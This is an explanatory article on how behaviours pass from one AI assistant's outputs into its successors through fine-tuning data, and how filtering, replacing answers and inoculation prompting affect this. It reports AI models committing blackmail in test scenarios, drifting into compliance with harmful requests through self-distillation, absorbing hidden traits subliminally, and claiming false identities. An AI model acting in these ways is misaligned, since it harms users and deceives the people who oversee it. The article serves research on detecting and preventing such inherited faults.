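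For an assistant, $m$ corresponds roughly to how often its base model would show the habit without having seen it in the SFT answers. A verbal tic that base models readily produce should therefore outlast one that they rarely produce. Developers use large SFT sets, so each generation may move the habit only slightly towards that base rate, and language models are not ideal Bayesian learners. Still, Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's own biases if the model learns from examples in its prompt in a way that approximates Bayes' rule. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) summarises the broader result that what a chain passes on eventually reflects its learners' own biases.

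If several assistants in a line share a habit, the first may have passed it down, or each may have drifted towards it independently because their base models have similar tendencies. The second explanation becomes more likely as the line gets longer. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by starting two lines from different teachers and checking whether the lines grow more alike.

### Losing variety

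Around 2023, AI researchers began using the term "model collapse" for the older fear that models trained on other models' outputs will narrow with each generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) applies the term both to models trained from scratch and to pretrained models that developers repeatedly fine-tune on synthetic data. The second case is closer to the subject here.

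Errors accumulate when each estimate relies only on data generated from the previous one. Suppose researchers estimate an average from $n$ real measurements with variance $\sigma^2$, giving an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. They then generate $n$ artificial measurements around that estimate with the same variance, discard the real ones and estimate again. The new estimate keeps the old error and adds another of the same expected size, so the expected squared error doubles. By the tenth estimate, it is ten times the original.

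Keeping the old data changes the outcome. The tenth batch of measurements is then only a tenth of the data, so it moves the estimate only a tenth as far and adds only a hundredth as much squared error. The total is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After ten estimates the error is 1.55 times the original, and never exceeds about 1.64 times. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this reasoning well beyond averages. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data.

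*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this, but both results can be true. It finds that the harm generally persists in any mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the harm can be greater for larger models when the synthetic data differ a lot from the real data. But it compares such a model with one trained on real data alone, whereas the work on accumulating data examines whether errors grow without limit. In the example above, the error is 1.64 times what it would have been, which is worse but bounded. Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means, and Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent runaway error but isn't necessary.

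These results are more reassuring about the knowledge of successive assistants than about their manner. Each successor's base model trains mainly on newly collected text, much of it still written by people, which protects rare facts and styles. But the assistant's manner comes largely from SFT, where old human demonstrations have almost disappeared. Keeping old answers doesn't help if earlier assistants wrote them, as when DeepSeek reused V3's data for R1.

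A habit that spreads is also a different problem from lost variety. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists the amplification of earlier models' artefacts separately from the runaway error it studied, and leaves the study of human-filtered data to future work. The guarantee that accumulating data prevents collapse therefore doesn't cover a scorer that slightly prefers outputs mentioning goblins.

### Ten generations in the laboratory

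Guo and colleagues' experiment is close to how a developer seeds a new model. They had Llama 2 7B continue passages of text, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on 50,000 of the continuations. They used that copy to generate the data for the next one, and continued this way for ten generations. Only text passed from one generation to the next, not weights. They repeated the chain five times and also ran the experiment with Mistral 7B.

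The models lost rare forms first. Of the 50 kinds of sentence construction measured, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its variety by the tenth generation, and the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Mary who left" disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic sentence structures after nearly nine. Irregular verb forms became 43% less common. The models had begun writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, but still mostly wrote "went" in the tenth.

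On a test of whether a model can combine familiar words and structures in new ways, accuracy rose from 34% to 39% over the first three generations, then fell to 21%. A developer that tested only the first two or three releases might have concluded that reuse was improving its models.

Selecting passages for clarity and consistency slowed the losses. A larger model scored the passages, and the researchers kept the best 70%. Irregular verbs then declined by 15% instead of 43%, and accuracy on the combination test was 41% in the tenth generation. Discarding 30% at random did not help preserve the systematic link between meaning and sentence structure. Lower sampling temperatures and smaller datasets made the turning point come earlier, as the theory of iterated learning predicts.

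These were small models from 2023 that continued ordinary text and never went through RL. Every generation used the same base model, whereas a real developer would normally bring in a new one trained on fresh human text. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) considers it plausible that real outcomes will be milder than those in small experiments and theoretical models.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report a more worrying kind of drift in assistants. They repeatedly trained open models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families to match the token probabilities that the same models produced when the prompt included a harmless addition. Each updated model then became the teacher for the next round. At first, the models refused or safely answered every harmful request in the training set. Over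 many rounds, they complied with harmful requests much more often, including requests they had not trained on, while their scores in mathematics and instruction following held up. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Each round in this experiment was a small update to one model, so it doesn't show what happens when a company builds a new assistant every few months. Harmless prompts chosen at random also didn't cause the drift. But these models developed a fault that was absent from the data and that no scorer favoured, even though the multi-round formula predicts no growth in such a fault. Nobody appears to have published a closer test, which would track a measured habit across several assistants, each built on a new base model and trained with RL before writing answers for the next.

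## Why filtering the data often fails

When a developer finds a bad habit in its old assistant's answers, deleting the answers that show it and training the new model on the rest often fails to remove the habit. Google DeepMind considers SFT a good place to correct Gemini's behaviour, but its researchers found that filtering the SFT data "frequently works surprisingly poorly". Filtering does remove some habits, mainly those taught by a distinct group of examples. Others persist even after the developer deletes every example that visibly shows them. In several of these cases, keeping the prompts and replacing their answers with better ones worked.

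### Finding the examples to delete

The simplest filter deletes every record that contains a word on a list, as OpenAI did to filter out mentions of goblins. This is easy to run, but it misses any wording that isn't on the list and deletes legitimate uses of the words that are. It is also little help against a habit such as flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary.

A developer can instead have a language model grade each record against a written description of the habit, then delete the records that score highest. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash score records from −5 to 5. For the habit of validating users' feelings, an answer that said "your feelings are valid" scored 5, and one that dealt only with the facts scored −5. A grader can recognise a habit in unfamiliar words, but it misses whatever the description leaves out.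 It also judges how a record reads, which may poorly predict what a model learns from it. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Attribution methods try to estimate the effect of training directly. The best known, influence functions, give each example $z$ the score

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

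where $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The part $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ estimates how the weights would shift if the example counted slightly more, and $\nabla_\theta \phi$ shows how the behaviour responds to each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, and extra emphasis on an example would raise the first by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.1. If the behaviour increases by 2 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, the example's influence is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers approximate $H$, often with a method called EK-FAC.

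These scores can reflect the wrong features. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) examined which training data influenced a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions pointed to data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Measuring influence on the model's internal representation of "evil" instead pointed to data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

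An influence score also estimates the effect of removing only a few examples, which is little help if the rest teach the same thing. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to general test questions about 45% of the time, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Deleting the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Deleting the fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. The influence scores were therefore informative, but filtering by them removed a lot of data for a small improvement. The examples were largely interchangeable, and training on a random 5% of them misaligned the model slightly more than training on all of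 them. The scores also worked best for the model that produced them, so a developer can't fully rely on scores from its old model when filtering data for a new one.

Activation scores need much less computation. Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) identifies a direction $v$ in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. As Kowal and colleagues describe it, the method scores a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$ as

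$$s(x,y) = v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the model's average activation on the training answer and $a(x,y')$ is its average activation on the answer it would currently give. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own, so training on it should move the model towards the trait. A developer can calculate this before any training takes place. For 1,000 examples it took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, and a simpler version that ignores the model's own answer took 57.

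Activation scores work less well when the training data don't resemble the behaviour they cause. Training on solutions with mathematical mistakes made a model slightly more "evil", but the simple version of the score sometimes failed entirely to pick out those solutions, probably because the mistakes themselves aren't evil.

All of these tools require the developer to know which habit to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find hidden traits without knowing them in advance. One teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the same base model on each. A trait unrelated to the tasks should shift the weights in a similar direction every time, so the developer looks for the change they share. That shared change would presumably include the teacher's harmless habits too.

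### Where deletion works

Rosser and Lee first tried their tools on an easy case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Each tool then chose 6,000 records to delete.

| How the researchers chose the records | Bad records among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
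|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during SFT | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as grader | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Filtering with the grader worked almost as well as filtering with perfect knowledge of which examples were bad. Filtering with the probe missed 1,417 bad examples but still removed most of the misalignment, so a filter doesn't always have to catch every one.

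Deleting data has also reduced a fault that nobody planted. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared the model's activations on compliant answers and refusals, then used the difference as a probe to rank 378,000 preference pairs. Deleting the top 30,000 and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%, without hurting the model's mathematics or making it refuse more harmless requests. Many of the top pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as better, and swapping their labels cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The largest cut, 84%, came from dropping the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with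 a grader.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* proposes inspecting preference data by concept before training, so that developers can fix problems without repeatedly guessing and retraining.

Kowal and colleagues had a similar success filtering OASST1, a set of conversations written by people, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5%, chosen with the simple activation score, gave the same conversation score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

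In all three cases, the fault came from records that a tool could distinguish from the rest, but an old assistant's habits may appear in nearly everything it writes.

### Who answered the prompts about dates

In June 2026 Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT and other models lack. When asked to summarise documents dated 2026, Gemini sometimes expressed doubt that it was 2026. It committed blackmail in a contrived scenario. When a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, its answers expressed distress, which a judge rated from 0 to 10.

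The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, with answers from different teachers. One version used Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The other three each used a single teacher, either Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

Blackmail and doubt about the date both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the student trained on Olmo's original answers. Among the students of Gemini, Kimi and GLM, those whose teachers showed more of a trait tended to show more of it too. Students expressed doubt about the date less often than their teachers, but committed blackmail more often.

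Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's SFT prompts replaced Gemini's own, but the choice of teacher made little difference. Pretraining also seems to matter, because Gemini's base model expressed more distress than Olmo's after both had trained on the same Olmo data.

To find out which answers carried the traits, the researchers mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's. When they picked one of the two at random for each prompt, doubt about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, while blackmail rose faster but less smoothly. They then singled out the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date.

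| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Doubt about the year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's | Absent |

Gemini's answers to 7% of the prompts were therefore enough to pass on doubt about the date. Replacing those answers removed the doubt, but deleting them did almost nothing. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that led either model to play a role. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays along with a scenario, and that students learn this readiness from ordinary role-play. Almost every other group of prompts they tried also affected blackmail, whereas only the date prompts had an unusual effect on doubt about the date.

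The SFT loss may explain why replacing the answers worked better. Deleting the date prompts stops training from rewarding doubt, but nothing in the remaining data penalises it. The student still has to respond to a document from 2026, and it does so by generalising from 9,266 other answers by Gemini. Replacement answers that accept the date penalise doubt directly, so the one-sixth threshold for filters doesn't hold here.

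### The same test with open models

The open replication in which a Llama student learned Qwen's denials about China also measured this difference. Gemma 4 31B, which committed blackmail almost every time in the test, answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. The researcher then trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an assistant from a different model family, on the answers. The table shows what happened when the researcher changed the 844 prompts that involved role-play.

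| Training | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None on Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5 9B | 8.7% |

Qwen's replacement answers removed most of the increase. Qwen committed blackmail only 2% of the time. But the trait doesn't pass to every student. Qwen3.5 9B's base model committed blackmail at most 1% of the time after the researcher trained it on Gemma's answers.

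Negative emotion also persisted after filtering. Gemma 3 27B is prone to distress, and the Qwen base model picked up a milder form of it from Gemma's answers. After a judge removed every record with any sign of negative emotion, 1,011 in all, the student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale. Removing every record flagged in any of several judging passes nearly doubled the deletions, to 1,988, but lowered the average only to 0.63. Both students still showed more distress than one trained on Llama's answers. The teacher therefore mattered here, whereas it didn't in Google DeepMind's experiment, possibly because Gemini's base model was already inclined towards distress.

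In the China experiment, a classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 records as sensitive, and deleting them didn't stop the student's denials. Adding honest answers to prompts about China removed most of the denials.

CTGT, a small AI company in San Francisco, found no such inheritance when it trained a student on DeepSeek's answers, as Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports. According to CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the training data contained nothing sensitive about China, but the open replication's data contained almost nothing sensitive either, so that alone can't explain the difference. CTGT's student, GPT-OSS, was a finished assistant that already had its own way of answering sensitive questions about China, and it trained on answers about finance. The Llama student was a base model that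 learned to be an assistant from Qwen's answers to general prompts. A new model that learns from its predecessor is more like the Llama student.

### Habits that come with being an assistant

Rosser and Lee's main experiment tested whether deleting training data can remove a model's everyday habits. They took Olmo 3 7B from just before SFT and trained it on about 25,000 records, a 1% sample of its SFT data. They chose seven habits that the model showed more often after SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, validating feelings and refusing harmful requests. They used tools to rank the records by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit. They then deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one trained on data missing the same number of randomly chosen records.

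For most of the habits, no tool clearly beat deleting records at random. One habit was telling users that their feelings were valid. About 50 of the 25,000 records paired the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". The researchers deleted the 2,500 records that seemed most responsible for the habit, but the model showed it as often as before. One tool appeared to reduce references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and also scored low on every other habit.

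Editing the answers didn't help with bold text either. The researchers removed the bold markers from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This result may not be robust. In a quick replication, one reader found that removing bold from the right records did help, and that the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before SFT, far more than in the original experiment.

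Training on coding problems alone brought out every habit except refusal, though some appeared less strongly. Coding answers contain few discussions of politics or feelings, so the model probably didn't learn these habits from examples of them. Rosser and Lee suspect it had already learned them as part of how an assistant behaves. Before SFT, Olmo goes through a stage of training on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning. SFT may mostly teach it to behave like an assistant consistently, which brings out the habits too. Starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," brought out some of the habits before any SFT, which supports this explanation. When the researchers began from a checkpoint without the 100-billion-token stage, deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

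Refusal was the exception throughout, since deleting the records that the grader or the probe selected made refusals less common, and adding such records to the coding data brought refusals back. So the developers who removed refusals from ChatGPT's answers in 2023 had picked one of the few habits that deleting records can reduce.

This was a small LoRA version of Olmo's SFT, and the retrained model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's released version. Full SFT has more opportunity to teach its own habits, so deleting data might have more effect there. But if a new base model has already absorbed an old assistant's manner from its pretraining text, filtering the SFT data won't remove it.

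### Competing explanations

The most ordinary explanation is that filters miss mild examples. An answer may contain a trace of irritation too faint for a judge to flag, and thousands of such answers could add up. These experiments don't rule this out. Deleting twice as many answers barely reduced the Qwen student's distress, but the remaining answers could have contained even fainter traces. Qwen's denials about China might likewise come from its answers about politics in general, which a filter for Chinese topics would not remove.

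Subliminal learning, the effect by which one model passed a love of owls to another through numbers, would defeat any filter that reads the text. In its account of that research, Anthropic warns that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle". Google DeepMind's results are evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. Kimi and GLM, which come from other developers, also influenced the student in line with their own traits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) confirms that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than within one. Subliminal learning remains a concern for a developer whose teacher and student share a base model.

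A filter can remove much of the data and still fail. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a filter that removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' outputs, but the trait still passed to the student models. The filter also distorted the data by removing every answer to some prompts, leaving as few as 22 of the original 60 prompts. That distortion can't fully explain why the trait passed, because it also passed with larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

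A third possibility is that the student infers a whole character from the answers. If the answers all fit an assistant that doubts the date, deleting the doubtful passages may not stop the student from inferring that character. In a simple version of this idea, the student learns that it is Gemini and adopts whatever it read about Gemini during pretraining. But the three traits Google DeepMind studied responded differently to the same changes, so identifying as Gemini is unlikely to explain all of them. The open replication tested the simple version by deleting every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

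A looser version, in which the student picks up several partly independent tendencies, fits the evidence better. It would explain how a student can learn blackmail from role-play and how coding problems can bring out an assistant's politics. But it is hard to disprove, because almost any pattern of inheritance fits some set of tendencies.

Finally, the prompts could be at fault. If no prompt shows the model how to react to repeated criticism, it falls back on whatever pretraining taught it, and deleting records can't supply the missing examples. Some prompts might also teach bad behaviour no matter how well the teacher answers them. Neither idea explains blackmail or doubt about the date, because the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the answers. Both remain plausible for Gemini's negative emotion, which changed with the prompts and hardly at all with the teacher.

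### Replacing and rewriting answers

Replacement has worked better than deletion, but the developer has to know which prompts to change. A developer could easily guess that dates are linked to doubt about the date, but not that role-play is linked to blackmail. A developer that searched its data for blackmail would have left the role-play unchanged. The replacement answers also bring their own author's habits into the data.

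Having the predecessor rewrite its own answers may not be enough to remove a hidden trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model with a hidden preference paraphrase text faithfully. The preference rose by up to 19 percentage points in a student built on the same model and trained on the paraphrases, and using text that contradicted the preference didn't prevent this. Narrower edits can also fail, because *A balloon effect* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can move to another route when researchers block one.

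### Naming the habit in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the original answers but adds an instruction to the training prompts to show the unwanted habit. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This is the reverse of prompt distillation, where the developer removes the instruction before training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, it learned to answer in English, often in capitals. In another test, they mixed Spanish answers with French ones and added the instruction only to the Spanish half, and the model learned to answer in French.

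The SFT loss plausibly explains this. The push on a token's raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If a model has a 1% chance of beginning in Spanish, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that chance to 95%, the push is only 0.05, so training puts less pressure on the model to make Spanish its default. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that only instructions describing the habit worked. They also found early signs that the method reduces subliminal learning.

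In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which users always proposed correct solutions to arithmetic problems, so the assistant always agreed. An accuracy filter would have kept all of these answers. With normal training, the model also learned to agree with wrong solutions. Adding an instruction to the training prompts saying that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy with most wordings, but usually made the model slightly less accurate on the same kind of problem.

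The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but had little effect on false agreement. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing several instructions before training and choosing the one that most strongly brings out the habit. This check failed with a base model because it didn't follow the instructions, although some of them still worked as inoculations. A developer seeding a new base model would have the same problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the trait they describe, even in models that can follow instructions.

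Inoculation doesn't erase a habit. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from inoculated models with certain prompts, including some that never asked for bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding the instruction to every record can leave such triggers behind and weaken habits the developer wants to keep. It recommends adding the instruction only to records that show the unwanted habit and giving clean records a variety of other prompts. This brings back the problem of finding the records that carry the habit.

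## Breaking the lineage on purpose, and what it costs

If filtering the predecessor's answers doesn't remove a habit, a developer can stop using those answers altogether. The training signal must then come from people, a different model, or rewards for the new model's own attempts. Developers have tried all of these, but none completely frees the new model from inherited habits.

### Going back to human writers

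Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023. It set aside most of its millions of SFT examples from outside datasets in favour of 27,540 examples from its own hired annotators, and the model improved. Its researchers then found that samples from the fine-tuned model were often as good as the annotators' answers, so Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

A small human-written dataset can still change a model a great deal. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But people can't write the billions of tokens of reasoning that developers now use in SFT.

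Microsoft is the best-known current developer to make a similar claim. Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch "without distillation from third-party models". The model scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, so avoiding other companies' models doesn't rule out strong results. Microsoft's earlier Phi models, by contrast, distilled OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

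Microsoft removed AI-written text from the model's pretraining sources, the commentator Bouchard explains in *Microsoft Says MAI-Thinking-1 Was Not Distilled From Another LLM*. It even excluded Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, because it couldn't trust what was there. But Bouchard also notes that during RL, Microsoft trained the model on outputs from its own earlier checkpoints and merged several specialists into it, so people didn't write all the data. Although Microsoft cut the link to other companies' assistants, the remaining links between its own versions can pass on habits in the same way.

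Thomson Reuters, which builds models for professional work, also avoids large-scale distillation. One reason it gives in the *Thomson technical report* is that a student model can rarely surpass its teacher. But the company starts from other developers' open-weight checkpoints, so its models inherit any habits in those weights.

Small models can perform much worse without synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) compared three 600-million-parameter models, one trained on a synthetic corpus that already contained instructions and answers, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDFs. Even after chat training, the Wikipedia and PDF models trailed the first by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. But the synthetic corpus was designed to teach these skills, unlike the other two, and MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that a much larger model can do without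 synthetic pretraining text.

### Rewards without examples

DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying RL directly to V3's base model, with no SFT. It rewarded correct final answers and outputs that followed a simple format. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes how the model learned its own reasoning strategies, such as checking its work, without following examples people selected. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

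R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and often mixed English with Chinese. The reward had no term for readability, so training put little pressure on the model to improve it. For R1, DeepSeek went back to SFT, starting with cleaned-up examples, and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the scores. It also reused some of V3's general SFT data, so R1, unlike R1-Zero, was again linked to older assistants through SFT. Even R1-Zero may have picked up some of their style, because V3's pretraining data included pages with answers by OpenAI's models.

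RL from scratch works best when the model already succeeds sometimes. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, RL alone raised a student's score on questions about long documents from 13.7 to 16.9. SFT on a teacher's answers raised it to 22.8, and following that with RL raised it to 24.6. The student was already a finished assistant, so a raw base model might have gained even less from RL alone.

In the same study, RL closed the gap between two teachers' students on the kind of task it trained, but the choice of teacher still mattered on a related benchmark of everyday tasks. After SFT, GLM-5.2's student scored three points lower than Qwen3.8's on the first kind of task. After RL, they scored 24.5 and 24.6 respectively on that kind of task, and 9.1 and 13.8 on the everyday tasks.

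### Why a new base model is not enough

Starting from a new base model prevents most of the hidden transfer that depends on shared weights, but the new model can still learn what is visible in its predecessor's answers. Llama and Gemma base models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues, despite their different pretraining.

The new base model's pretraining data may also include a great deal of its predecessor's writing. Most pretraining text comes from the public internet, so models probably absorb other models' outputs there, as *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out. The web also contains descriptions of well-known assistants, including complaints about phrases they often repeat.

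There is evidence that models learn how particular assistants write. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the author without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 named it for 64% of the texts by the older three, but for only one of 1,792 texts by the newer ones. This pattern makes sense if the detectors learned each model's style from text that had accumulated online.

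A new base model might therefore already be able to imitate its predecessor's style, and training it to use the same name could bring that style out. Desai and colleagues didn't test this, and Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that a shared name explains little of Gemini's inherited behaviour. Still, a developer that removes all of the predecessor's answers from its SFT data could find the old style in the new model.

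The Korean company Motif Technologies partly broke the lineage with *Motif 3*, released in August 2026, by restarting from the pretrained checkpoint instead of continuing from its preliminary assistant. This discarded any habit that existed only in the preliminary model's weights. But the preliminary model still influenced the data, because its failures determined which situations the corrected examples covered. Motif doesn't say who or what wrote the corrections.

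The pretrained checkpoint had also seen instruction-like data, including a dataset Nvidia made for this purpose, so going back to it still meant starting from a model that had seen an assistant's answers.

### A different teacher brings its own style

The easiest way to replace the predecessor is often to have another model answer the same prompts. Doing so removed Gemini's doubt about the date, for example, but the replacement model has its own tendencies.

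Moonshot's Kimi line may be an example. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts from the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. They did the same for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The detectors found the same dry wit in these texts as in Claude's, and some also cited Claude's spaced dashes and habit of closing on a quotation. Anthropic has accused both developers of training on Claude's outputs, and Desai and colleagues consider the results consistent with the accusation.

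However, a detector that doesn't recognise a new model may name a familiar company instead. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also attributed most of the original Kimi K2's texts to Claude. But they found far more of Claude's traits in K3's writing than in K2's, and a separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift.

Moonshot disputes a related charge that it distilled K3 from Claude Fable 5. The blogger ignacyr reports in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper* that Moonshot replied that 37 days between the two releases was too little time to train such a model. That argument doesn't rule out training on earlier Claude models.

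Switching to a new teacher can also bring back some of the predecessor's influence, if the new teacher is an open model that learned from the predecessor. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers sampled about 930,000 examples from a post-trained model, and these resembled the model's original training data. A new model trained on the samples performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it was worse at following instructions. A model's outputs can therefore carry much of what its own teachers taught it.

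### The wrong name

Some student models copy the teacher's style and also give its name as their own. If the training answers include "I'm ChatGPT, made by OpenAI", SFT trains the student to produce that sentence like any other.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested how often 16 models claimed a false identity. They hid questions about the model's name, developer and country in stories, puzzles and pictures, and asked up to three follow-up questions. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano almost never did. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

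Developers seem able to correct this quickly. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had stronger identity training, but they didn't test this. A name is much easier to remove than a way of reasoning because it is easy to search for in the data. Removing the name may leave other habits in place. For example, a student of Gemma stopped calling itself Gemma but remained just as prone to distress.

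A model's false claim about its identity is also weak evidence of whose outputs it was trained on. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked whether it was Claude, it typically said that it was and that Anthropic had trained it. The question may have prompted that answer. Kimi K2.5 also often misidentified itself, but Fable 5.2 nearly always attributed Kimi's writing to its actual developer, Moonshot.

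### When the teacher doesn't suit the student

Training on a stronger model's answers can make a student model worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on answers to programming problems from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. They compared this with several other ways of producing answers, including their own method, TESSY, in which the teacher and student write each answer together.

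| Who wrote the training answers | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Student, with the teacher choosing the best of five | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher for half the examples, student for half | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Teacher and student together (TESSY) | 36.7 | 25.4 |

A smaller experiment on science questions kept only correct answers, so wrong answers couldn't explain the result. The teacher's data still lowered Qwen's score by 5.11 percentage points, from 60.16 to 55.05. TESSY's data raised it by 2.72 points, to 62.88.

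Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to differences in style. They divide the SFT loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{capability}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

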